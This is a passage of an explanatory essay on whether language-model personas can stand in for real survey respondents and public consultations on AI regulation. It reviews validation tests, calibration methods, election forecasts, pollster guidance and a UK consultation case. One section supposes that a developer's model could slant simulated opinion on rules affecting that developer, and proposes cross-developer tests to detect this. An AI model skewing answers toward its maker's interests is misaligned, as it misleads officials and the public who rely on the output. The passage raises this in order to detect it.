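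This design suits AI policy because it scores the whole distribution of answers and would expose a model that is accurate only for some groups. But the project's announcement describes a pilot and contains no scores, so it is not yet evidence for or against simulation. Future scores could also be inflated if a model has trained on published Global Dialogues results, because it could recall answers instead of predicting them.

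The direct evidence is thin. It consists mainly of one European survey, two surveys about automated vehicles, Verasight's question about AI skills, and Peng's studies of hiring and online platforms. None of them tests whether a simulation can predict opinion on licences for AI training, liability for accidents or the risk of human extinction.

### Testing for the developer's interest

Using a model to simulate public opinion on AI regulation creates a possible conflict of interest that is absent for a topic like zoning, because the company that trained the model might gain or lose from the policy. The company could bias the answers without intending to. Its training guidelines might make the model cautious about criticising AI companies, or its own policy papers might make up a noticeable part of the training text on an obscure proposal.

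The direction of any bias is hard to guess because licensing, for example, would cost a large developer money but might keep out smaller rivals. The four models that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, showed no general bias in favour of AI. But these results are weak evidence about rules that would bind the developers themselves, because most people's views on AI at work have little effect on a developer's legal obligations and the models differed in size and capability.

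A better test would give the same personas and questions to models from several developers and compare the results with a new human survey. The questions should include rules that affect the developers differently. Suppose that developer A sells advertising in its chatbot, while developer B lets anyone download its models. With invented figures, the shares in favour of three rules might be:

| Proposed rule | People | A's model | B's model |
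|---|---|---|---|
| Ban advertising in chatbots | 60% | 52% | 59% |
| Ban downloads of the most capable models | 45% | 44% | 36% |
| Require licences for chemical plants | 80% | 78% | 79% |

A's model understates support for the advertising ban by eight points, and B's model understates support for the download ban by nine. Both are nearly right about support for the other company's rule and for the chemical plant rule. Neither a general bias against regulation nor general inaccuracy could explain this pattern. One pair of rules would prove little, because models make large errors on individual questions for many reasons. The test would need dozens of rules, and the pattern would have to recur across most of them.

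Developer bias is harder to test for when a rule burdens the whole industry. If every company's model understated support for licensing by eight points, the cause could be the companies' shared interest or similar training text. Including models from universities or nonprofits would help, though many of them are trained on text from the same websites or from the companies' own models. Researchers could also compare a model before and after instruction tuning, since a bias that appeared only afterwards would be more likely to come from the developer's choices than from the original training text.

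The human survey needs care because people who answer online surveys may be unusually familiar with AI. In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot or similar tool. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put the figure at 58%. The surveys may have defined use differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap. The online sample was designed to match the population on age, gender and region, so checking those traits would not have revealed the problem. If regular users are friendlier to AI companies than other people, a model with the same bias would look accurate when compared with such a panel.

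The researchers should therefore use a probability sample that includes people who rarely go online. They should interview people after the latest training cutoff of any model in the test, and collect all the simulated answers before publishing the human ones. Each question should have at least two wordings and a "don't know" option. Pew Research Center already assigns its panel members at random to one of two forms in its AI survey, and the same method would work here. If changing the wording shifts people's answers by 12 points and the models differ by only three, wording matters more than the choice of developer.

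## Testing and correcting simulations with human answers

A pollster who draws a random sample can defend the result by describing how the sample was drawn, even on a question nobody has asked before. The seller of a simulated public has no such procedure to point to and, like a weather forecaster, relies on a record of past accuracy. A good record on presidential approval is little help to a client who wants to know what people think about licences for AI training. Verasight's most elaborate simulation, for instance, was close on approval, but Morris and colleagues found much larger errors on less familiar questions.

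In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement must refer to something that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast predicts a quantity that has yet to occur, so even an accurate forecast is not a measurement. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast, because nobody needs to interview voters to predict an election. He considers language models excellent at prediction and mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

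Real polls are partly forecasts too, because pollsters use models to adjust for the people who don't answer. Recht also asks which result to believe when simulated and human answers differ, as they did in the Pew study by Smith and colleagues. In that case it is reasonable to believe the human answers. Pew recruited its panel at random and recorded what the members said, which gives some reason to trust its figures before anyone checks them, whereas simulated figures must first be compared with human answers. No ballot count will ever be available to check a survey of opinion on licensing, so a good human survey is the best benchmark, even if it is a few points off.

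### Questions outside the training data

A model trained on the published results of old polls can predict those results accurately from memory. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of the 53 tested the models on new scenarios.

Developers of the largest models usually publish a training cutoff date but not the training text, so a researcher can't check whether a question is in it. The researcher can instead use a model with published training text, or write new questions and survey people with them after the cutoff.

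Researchers can also test a simulation fairly when the model may have memorised some of the answers. Suppose a ministry lists 200 questions about AI policy that it might want to ask. It picks 40 at random and puts them to a human sample. It uses 20 of these to choose the best prompt and the other 20 to measure the simulation's error. Because the test questions were chosen at random, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error on the 160 questions that nobody has asked. Hullman and colleagues credit Manning and Horton with a test of this design.

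This restores random selection, but of questions instead of people. The result applies only to the ministry's list of questions, and it gives only the average error across them. If that average is six points, the error on the licensing question could still be 20.

### Baselines, repeat runs and a second human sample

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. In their July 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared four language models with what they call a demographic lookup, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among other people with the same traits. On American social attitudes, the lookup predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best language model only matched it, and a standard regression on the same traits reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup got 38.8% right and the language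 models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse.

Exact matches are a harsh test on a ten-point scale, so Chen and colleagues also gave credit for near misses. The models still did worse than the lookup. They did much better on the overall distribution of answers, the result sellers are most likely to advertise.

The lookup uses human answers to the same question, which a builder with a new question won't have. The benchmark therefore shows that simulation adds nothing about individuals once a survey exists. For a new question, a fairer baseline is the closest existing poll. Suppose an old poll found 70% support for regulating AI in general, a simulation gives 68% for licences, and a new survey finds 60%. The simulation was eight points off, but reusing the old figure would have been ten points off. A client should know before paying for the simulation that it improved accuracy by two points.

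Repeating a run is an easy test of stability. When Chen and colleagues ran identical prompts twice, 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed, as did 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of both models' answers to the American questions. On the World Values Survey, it changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's. A seller who reports only that repeated runs agree therefore leaves out most of the instability.

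Missing answers can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. When researchers asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B for probabilities on the World Values Survey, 85% of its output was unusable. On the American questions, 57% was unusable, and the model's accuracy was 51% excluding those cases but 22% counting them as wrong.

The upper benchmark for a simulation is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues report that one set of digital twins predicted people's answers 88% as well as people repeated them. Such figures still need a baseline, because giving everyone the most common answer also scored well on a similar scale in the interview study by Park and colleagues. For percentages, the equivalent of self-consistency is a second human sample. On an evenly split question, two random samples of 500 people will differ by about 2.5 points on average,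 so a simulation that misses by 2.5 points is doing as well as anyone could ask, while a miss of eight points leaves room for improvement.

Chen and colleagues use their results to draw up a checklist for people who build simulations. Builders should report accuracy separately for individuals and for totals, include simple baselines, and measure how strongly traits such as party determine the simulated answers. They should also check whether a decision based on simulated groups would have been wrong, and report how many answers were unusable. They shouldn't assume that a larger model is safer, or make claims beyond the population and subject they tested. The check on decisions matters most for policy. When the question was whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real answers differed by less than five points between education levels while simulated answers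 differed by 74, so an official relying on the simulation would have planned for a conflict between graduates and everyone else that did not exist.

### Checks that need few human answers

All these tests require human answers, which the buyer hoped to avoid paying for. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two cheaper checks that a builder can run before deciding whether a full test is worth the money.

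One check tests whether a simulation's ratings are arithmetically consistent. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women rate it at 4, the average person's rating has to lie between 2 and 4, so a simulation that returns 5 is wrong whatever the public thinks. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to produce the average on every claim about a topic, since the population should not change from one claim to the next.

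The other check compares the simulation with what people familiar with the subject expect. For example, men and women in the simulation should agree that the claim "a circle is round" is harmless but differ on some claims about abortion.

Neumann and colleagues tried the checks on nine models, which rated how much harm 160 claims might do to particular groups. No model passed the full assessment. On four divisive topics, the researchers checked whether the model's average rating of each claim fell between men's and women's average ratings. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 met this test for at least 80% of claims, and only two did for at least 90%. In 19 of the 96, a single mix of men and women could explain the model's averages.

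The comparison with expectations is easier to read in points on the six-point scale. These figures show how much higher women's ratings were than men's:

| | Claims about abortion | Obviously true or false claims |
|---|---|---|
| People (small sample) | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
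| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |

The newer models' answers showed almost none of the human disagreement over abortion. One of the oldest models came closest to the human figure on that topic, but it exaggerated the gap between men and women by about a point on entertainment, health and the weather.

"None passed" is somewhat harsh. GPT-4.1 failed on the obvious claims because of a 0.12-point gap, which is statistically significant but too small to matter. The arithmetic check is also hard to pass for a model that rates men and women almost alike, because the average must then fall within a very narrow range. The missing gap on abortion is more serious, and it would remain under any threshold.

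Neumann and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some human ratings to learn from. Fine-tuning it on 40 claims made it match expectations on every topic, but made it worse at keeping the average rating between those of men and women. Adding similar rated claims to the prompt had nearly the opposite effect. The average usually fell between the two groups, but no single mix of men and women could explain it on any topic. Correcting the error a client checks for may therefore leave another in place.

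A builder could run the arithmetic check on support for licensing in an afternoon. If simulated support is 55% among graduates and 62% among everyone else, but 70% among "adults", the simulation fails, because the figure for all adults must lie between the other two. But a simulation that overstates every group's support by ten points would pass, because its average would also be ten points too high.

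### The 2026 midterm elections

The American elections of November 2026 allowed a test that no model could pass from memory. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races, which the company froze five weeks before the vote. It drew 1,000 personas per state from population data adjusted to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how each persona would vote. The comparison is with polling averages from the same day:

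| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight calculated the typical error as a root-mean-square, which is the square root of the average squared error across races. An error of 8.3 points in the margin means each party's share was off by about four points.

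The polls were also poor, but slightly better than the simulation. Most of the difference comes from the shared lean. Without it, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. All 14 races took place on the same day in the same national mood, so the lean is closer to a single observation than to 14, and a different year could reverse the order. Verasight also sells human surveys, and it used preliminary returns. The test does show that a careful simulation with a current model did not beat ordinary polling averages on a subject well suited to simulation.

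The personas got the direction of most demographic divides right but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. Past vote or party does little to predict what people in these groups will do next, and the same may be true of most of the public on AI licensing.

A separate simulation of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, and took them through the mental steps of answering a survey question. The simulation put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. That benchmark is not the election result, and some of the ten-point gap may be polling error, since the Senate polls understated the Democrats. Compared with using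 purely demographic personas, adding this detail moved the estimate in the direction of the polling average, but too far. Personas given recent news leaned further towards the Democrats than those without it, although that difference is uncertain.

One simulation leaned Republican and the other Democratic in the same election season, so a client would have to measure each simulation's lean separately.

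Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for the method. Party predicts most votes, every state has a previous result to start from, and pollsters publish hundreds of surveys on the same choice in nearly the same words. A question on licences for AI training has no previous result and few polls, and party may not predict the answer well. Its wording can also change the result by more than the simulation's error, a problem elections avoid because the ballot paper has one wording. A seller who succeeds at elections has shown that the system can combine party and past votes sensibly, which is of little use on questions where neither determines the answer.

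### When a close match is not enough

Most published evidence for simulation relies on what Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. Researchers show that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then use the model's answers in place of people's in a related setting. The match in the first setting doesn't limit how wrong the model can be in the second.

Reproducing known effects is limited evidence that a simulation is accurate, because a model that predicted an effect every time would reproduce them all. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues on 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the success rate fell from 77% to 42%.

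High accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Suppose 60% of 1,000 Democrats and 40% of 1,000 Republicans support licences, and a simulation gives the right answer for 90% of the people in each party. If its mistakes turn 100 Democratic opponents into supporters and 100 Republican supporters into opponents, simulated support is 70% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans. The gap between the parties doubles from 20 points to 40, while overall support stays at 50%. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, described by Hullman and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

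A researcher can safely substitute simulated answers for human ones only if they know that the model did not train on the questions and that its errors are unrelated to anything in the analysis. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure of the second condition would no longer need the simulation. They instead recommend statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to estimate and remove the model's error.

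### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

The best-known calibration method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher surveys a modest number of people, builds a persona for each of them, and simulates a much larger set of personas from the same population. The simplest version is:

corrected estimate = simulated average for all personas + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the survey

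Suppose 60% of 500 people support licences, and 66% of the personas built from those same people do. The simulation is six points too high. If 68% of another 10,000 personas support licences, the corrected estimate is 68 − 6 = 62%. This is higher than the survey's 60% because support is two points higher among the 10,000 personas than among the first 500, which suggests that the people surveyed happened to be slightly less favourable than the population.

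How far to believe that suggestion depends on how well the personas track the people they represent. A tuned version of the formula includes a weight, λ:

tuned estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average in the survey − simulated average for all personas)

With λ = 1 this is the simple formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. With λ = 0.2, the estimate in the example is 60% plus 0.4 percentage points, or 60.4%. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

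The gain depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own personas. With the best λ and a very large number of personas, the simulated answers account for a share r² of the variation in the human ones. Only the remaining 1 − r² contributes to sampling error, so the survey is as precise as one with a larger sample:

effective sample = n / (1 − r²)

For 500 people, of whom 60% support licences:

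| Correlation (r) | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.3 points |
| 0.2 | 521 | 4.2 points |
| 0.35 | 570 | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 667 | 3.7 points |
| 0.7 | 980 | 3.1 points |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 1.9 points |

At a correlation of 0.2, roughly the average for the digital twins in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, thousands of personas add as much precision as 21 extra interviews. Tuning λ matters a great deal at that level. If the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, the simple formula with λ = 1 reduces the effective sample to 313, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate from the human answers alone.

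This gain from calibration depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals, which is what simulations do worst, and not on whether it gets the national total right. A simulation that overstates everyone's support by 20 points can still be very useful if it puts people in the right order, because the correction removes the 20 points. A simulation that can't tell supporters from opponents adds no precision, even if it matches the total exactly. Personas with only age, sex and education can add very little when a pollster weights to the census, because the weighting already uses what those traits reveal about opinion.

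Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić reports a gain of about 15% for a national diet survey, where adding 10,000 simulated answers to 100 real ones was equivalent to surveying about 15 more people. The gain there is limited because people who fit the same persona can eat very different amounts. Among women in their late sixties with the same weight range, ethnicity and diet, daily intake ran from about 500 to 2,500 calories.

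The correction makes a simulation agree with the human survey, so the corrected figure keeps any error that arose because worried people were more likely to answer or respondents overstated their support to look responsible. Each small group also needs its own human respondents, because a correction estimated from White Republicans may be wrong for Black Republicans. Hullman and colleagues caution that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably may not need the model. The method makes most sense where interviews are expensive and small gains in precision are valuable, as in some health research.

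Gligorić suggests a different way to save money by interviewing more people where the model is least confident. Researchers would then use the simulation to help choose whom to interview, while still collecting the answers from people.

### How many people a model is worth

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the question itself, so a minister can't use it for a proposal she wants to keep secret. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method that needs human answers only to similar questions.

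They start with the problem of false precision. In their example, 40% of people would say yes, but the model's personas say yes 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes the true 40%. Between these numbers, the interval's width accurately reflects how little anyone can learn from the model.

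To find the right number for a new question, the builder takes a set of calibration questions that people have already answered. For each one, the builder computes an interval from the first k simulated answers, which in the simplest version is:

simulated share ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × C / k)

p is the simulated share, and C, which Huang and colleagues set at 2 in their experiments, is a factor above 1 that widens the interval. The builder raises k until the intervals start to miss the human results too often, then uses the last acceptable k for the new question. Dividing that k by C gives the number of people whose answers would be as informative as the model's.

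For a 95% interval, the method allows misses on only 2.5% of the calibration questions, because the human results also contain sampling error. With 20 questions, that means no misses. If the simulation is within three points on 19 of them and 29 points off on the other, the interval has to be wide enough to cover the 29-point error. A random sample of about 11 people would have the same margin, so the simulation is only as informative as that sample, however many personas the seller generated and however accurate it looks on average.

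Huang and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, on 385 opinion questions from Pew's panel and 412 school mathematics questions. The intervals covered the human results at about their stated rate. However, usefulness varied substantially between models and between the two subjects, so a single "accuracy" figure for a product means little.

The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set. If a builder calibrates on familiar Pew questions and then asks about AI licences, the interval may be far too narrow, and nothing in the simulation will show this. A government could pay for human answers to questions on related matters, such as liability for accidents or safety tests for medicines and aircraft, without disclosing its proposal. Someone would still have to defend the judgement that these questions are similar enough to the ones about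 AI licences.

### What the pollsters' association accepts

The May 2026 task force report from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, rates simulated answers the riskiest of the core AI tasks it considers. It accepts them for pretesting, pilot work and exploratory checks, provided researchers label them clearly. For example, a team might run personas through a questionnaire to find a question that nobody can reach or a combination of answers that sends people round in a loop. Such errors are easy to confirm once found.

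Choosing between policies or wordings this way is less safe. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation as a way to decide which studies to run on people, but warn that small biases can produce many false leads when the real effects are small. A later human survey will reveal bad options that the personas liked, but not good ones that the team dropped because the personas disliked them.

The task force considers it more dangerous to fill gaps in a human survey with simulated answers, especially for groups with few or no real respondents. It suspects that the populations that cost most to reach are also those that models simulate worst, which would undercut one of the main arguments for the method. It calls datasets made entirely of simulated answers "particularly risky". It places them more or less outside the total survey error framework, which assumes a human respondent, and declines to call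 them samples, though it doesn't ban them. It also notes that the profession has not agreed when, if ever, a simulated answer can replace a human one.

Its advice on testing fits the evidence from elections and opinion questions. Researchers should not assume that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or that it will keep doing well, since companies update their models without notice. They should also not rely on language models alone to evaluate the work of language models.

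The task force says every study that uses AI should disclose which tasks AI performed, how many humans responded, and how people validated and supervised the work. Studies that others may want to reproduce should document more. The task force says it is addressing people who design and interpret surveys, not vendors, so a company like Aaru could reasonably reply that the rules are not meant for it. Aaru's clients would find the rules harder to avoid. Under these rules, Heartland Forward would have had to disclose that its maternal health poll had no human respondents.

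## What a consultation does besides estimating opinion

Even if a simulated public gives an accurate estimate that 60% of people support AI training licences, the minister may not know that her definition of "training" covers a hospital that adapts a model to read its own scans. Nobody outside the ministry has had a chance to argue with the plan, either. Both problems would remain if the estimate came from a good opinion poll.

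In 2010, the British government announced that from April 2013 it would give councils less money to relieve poorer households of council tax, a local tax on homes. In 2012, Haringey council in London drew up a plan to pass the shortfall on to working-age claimants. Parliament had required councils to consult before adopting such a scheme. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) records that the council delivered questionnaires to about 36,000 households and received 1,251 completed ones, plus 36 letters and emails. On whether the cut should fall equally on all working-age claimants, 43% agreed and 44% disagreed.

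The consultation was nearly useless as an estimate of opinion, because the respondents had selected themselves and were about evenly divided. But the council exempted disabled people from the cut, partly because of the responses, and later lost a court case over how it had consulted.

### New facts and objections

According to the court, consultation tends to improve decisions because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and tests it properly. A simulated public can do part of this. Officials need human answers to check a simulated percentage, but they can judge an objection on its merits, whatever its source. If a persona objects that the licensing bill covers hospitals, the ministry's lawyers can check this by reading the bill.

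A consultation can raise concerns its organisers did not foresee, which is the best reason to let personas answer in their own words. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Too Open for Opinion?*. Of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed, only 11 used any free text and four relied mainly on it. They expect open answers to bring up unanticipated views, reduce steering by fixed options, and show how a model interpreted the question. Their case rests largely on human surveys, where open questions do turn up unexpected concerns. The evidence on models is less encouraging. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), simulated focus groups kept repeating the same opinions and soon ran out of new ones.

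Some facts are also unlikely to be in any training text. Only the hospital knows how often it adapts its model, and only a claimant in Haringey knows what she would give up to pay a new tax bill of about £300 a year. A language model can write a convincing paragraph in her voice, but the paragraph isn't evidence that anyone is in her position. Officials can use it as a lead, but they then have to ask people whether it is true.

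Haringey's questionnaire left out the council's other options, which were to raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves. Paul Nicolson, a clergyman and anti-poverty campaigner, wrote in to say that other councils were absorbing the cut and to ask why Haringey could not. Haringey's officials had already considered and rejected this option in a report that July. The residents needed to know about it so that they could argue for it. A language model simulating Nicolson might well have raised the same point with officials, but that would not have helped the residents.

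### A chance to change one's mind

People who take part in a consultation may learn something and change their view. This is harder to simulate than a poll, because the model has to predict how each person would react to new information. Jang and colleagues also simulated deliberation among their Korean personas. They argue that personas should first reproduce the public's starting opinions, which theirs did not do.

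Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested changes of mind directly. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings on five policy areas, discussed them, and answered the same questions before and after. Wali and Tayyab gave the briefings to personas with the same people's traits. These are the changes in hostility towards the opposing party, measured on scales from 0 to 10:

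| | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The voters became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, three other models' personas improved five to seven times as much as the voters did, and DeepSeek's personas barely changed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models because the voters also talked to each other, although Wali and Tayyab report consistent results after adding simulated discussion. All five models are also now some way behind the best.

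The control experiment is more damaging. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in the people who had deliberated about politics. For Gemini, this was more than half the fall seen with the real briefing, so a builder who saw only the briefing result might have wrongly credited the arguments with the whole improvement.

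Even if a model predicted these changes perfectly, the minister would learn only what the public would think after a discussion that never took place. Suppose it forecast that support for licences would rise from 60% to 75% once people had heard the arguments. Actual support would still be 60%, and she would be introducing the law to people who had not heard the arguments.

### Consent, authorship and the duty to answer

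Besides better information, the court gave two reasons for consulting. Consultation spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if a decision about them were made without them, and it reflects the democratic principle. Lord Reed, one of the judges, said the aim in Haringey's case was to "ensure public participation in the local authority's decision-making process".

A person who answers a consultation participates in this sense even if she loses the argument. She has chosen to speak, decided what to say in her own name, and may have supplied a sentence that ends up in the final scheme. She can also refuse to answer, or tell officials that they are asking the wrong question. The warehouse clerk in Ohio is a persona and does none of this, and the real women she resembles do not know that anyone has spoken for them.

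Officials also owe real respondents some kind of answer, and those respondents, unlike simulated personas, can notice when none comes and do something about it. When Nicolson wrote to Haringey, the council replied that his email did not make clear which group he wanted to protect. That exchange later helped to show the court that the council had treated the other options as irrelevant. The case existed only because single mothers who had previously paid no council tax brought it.

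The protection has limits. The Supreme Court found the consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one because the scheme had been in force for well over a year. A council can also consult properly, reject every objection and go ahead with its plan. But it must seriously consider the objections, and a judge may later examine whether it did.

### Could simulated comments satisfy the law?

British courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, four requirements named after a 1985 case about school closures. The Supreme Court endorsed them in the Haringey judgment. A simulation runs into difficulty with each:

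| Requirement | If officials consult only personas |
|---|---|
| Consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage | Officials can simulate early, but the people affected don't know that anything is open to change |
| Give enough reasons for an intelligent response | The model receives the reasons and the public doesn't |
| Allow adequate time to respond | The model needs seconds, and the public gets no time at all |
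| Conscientiously take the responses into account | Officials can study the output, but nobody has responded |

The statute in Haringey's case also required the council to consult "persons" likely to have an interest in the scheme. A simulated persona pays no council tax and has no interest in it. The 2014 judgment does not discuss language models, but it is hard to see how simulated comments could satisfy such a duty.

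The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* also supports this conclusion. The institute, a British training body, warns officials about campaigns that submit hundreds of near-identical AI-generated responses, and says that treating manufactured responses as genuine is a failure of process. The same objection would seem to apply if officials manufactured the responses themselves.

Lord Reed noted that the common law imposes no general duty to consult people affected by a measure. Unless a statute, a promise or an established practice creates one, a British minister may rely freely on personas, provided she doesn't call the exercise a consultation. She may also run a simulation before a real consultation, as long as she hasn't made up her mind by the time people reply.

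### The case for simulating anyway

Real consultations fall well short of the ideal. In Haringey, roughly one household in 29 returned a questionnaire, even though households had a direct financial interest and a free reply envelope. A consultation on AI licensing would probably hear from large developers, trade associations and campaign groups, but from few of the people who might lose a job or be refused a loan because of an AI system. Officials who have read 400 submissions may be confident that they know what the public thinks and be quite wrong.

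A simulation could prompt officials to look for people missing from the consultation. If personas of care workers keep raising a problem that no submission mentions, an official can call a care home. The simulation is a weaker argument for not consulting care workers at all, because AAPOR's task force suspects that models are worst at simulating the groups that are hardest to reach. A random-sample survey would be the obvious way to estimate the share of the public on each side.

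Confidentiality is a better argument for simulation, since a government can't publish a draft tax change or an unpatched security weakness and invite comments. In such cases a simulation replaces a conversation among a handful of officials, and it may well produce an objection none of them thought of. Nobody loses a right to be heard, because the government wasn't going to consult the public at that stage. The risk is that ministers treat the simulation as public approval once they announce the policy.

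Officials can also pretest a consultation document on personas, a use that AAPOR's task force accepts, and correct confusing questions before people see them.

Cost is a less persuasive reason to simulate the public, because AI can also make it cheaper to consult real people. A government description of the British reading tool, DSIT's *Consult*, says that analysing responses by hand can take many months and that a cheaper method might allow more consultations. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90% in a pilot with local planning authorities. One authority let people opt out of having AI summarise their comments. About 5% did, and staff read those responses themselves.

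Using AI to summarize responses has its own legal risk. The Consultation Institute argues that if the summary omits or distorts what people said, officials have not conscientiously considered their views, however good the report looks. But somebody can check for such errors by comparing the summary with the original letters.

### When simulated focus groups are defensible

Novelli and colleagues offer the most detailed rules for deciding when simulation is acceptable. They write about political parties, which use focus groups (small, moderated discussions) for two purposes. Sometimes a party wants to understand how people form and justify their views together. At other times it wants to choose between messages. For the first purpose they rule simulation out altogether, because models tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. For choosing between messages,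 the requirements rise with the cost of a mistake:

| Use | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas invented from a prompt, or based on data about voters |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Personas based on data, with a check against real people as needed |
| High-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising | Personas checked against real people, plus live testing before launch |
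| Understanding how people form views together | A human focus group, whatever the stakes |

Under these rules, a ministry could use personas to discard the worst of six explanations of AI licensing, but not to find out why people distrust the companies that would hold the licences. The thresholds are reasoned judgements, and nobody has tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. They do address a risk that accuracy scores can't measure, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". A faction that dislikes one simulation can keep commissioning others until it gets the answer it wants. Human focus groups can be abused the same way, but each attempt takes weeks and costs money.

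Novelli and colleagues also worry that parties will lose the skill of listening. Staff who rely on simulations for several campaigns get less practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or noticing when a silence matters. Novelli and colleagues reject the comparison with earlier worries about calculators, because this kind of judgement takes years of practice and can't be rebuilt in the middle of an election. They add that keeping experienced researchers does no good if nobody consults them. They concede that a party with no tradition of qualitative research might gain from simulation, since it may otherwise have no such evidence.

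In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, raised a different objection. Political leaders help to set the public's agenda, so if they repeat a model's account of public opinion in speeches, people may come to believe that the public holds views that exist only in the model's output. The Axios story about maternal health, which reported what a "majority of people" trust, shows how this could begin. Stromer-Galley added that human focus groups were always a simulation too, and often failed to capture the public. That is true, but a participant in a human group can tell a reporter that the party misheard her.

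### Agents briefed by real people

The personas discussed so far don't represent particular people. An AI agent can interview a real person and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Such an agent has a principal, in the legal sense of someone who authorised it, and the principal can say whether it represented them properly. This makes the agent more like a lawyer than a survey respondent. A digital twin is somewhere in between, because its builder has a real person's answers but not necessarily permission to speak for that person on a new question.

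*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this idea on AI policy. The team comes from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, an AI developer with an interest in how governments consult on AI. Each agent interviews its principal, then joins a written discussion in which every agent posts one message per round. Another AI program, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion proceeds.

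The researchers first had AI agents represent invented personas. In each of 1,000 discussions, five agents drafted rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group they had not joined.

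A minister who relied on these discussions would have concluded that the public was nearly unanimous on a subject few people have heard of. The discussions did produce some less obvious ideas, including protection for an AI agent that reports another's misconduct, which appeared in 35 policies. An official looking for ideas could use that one, but she couldn't infer from the near-total agreement whether the public would be divided over it.

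### Who gets influence among agents

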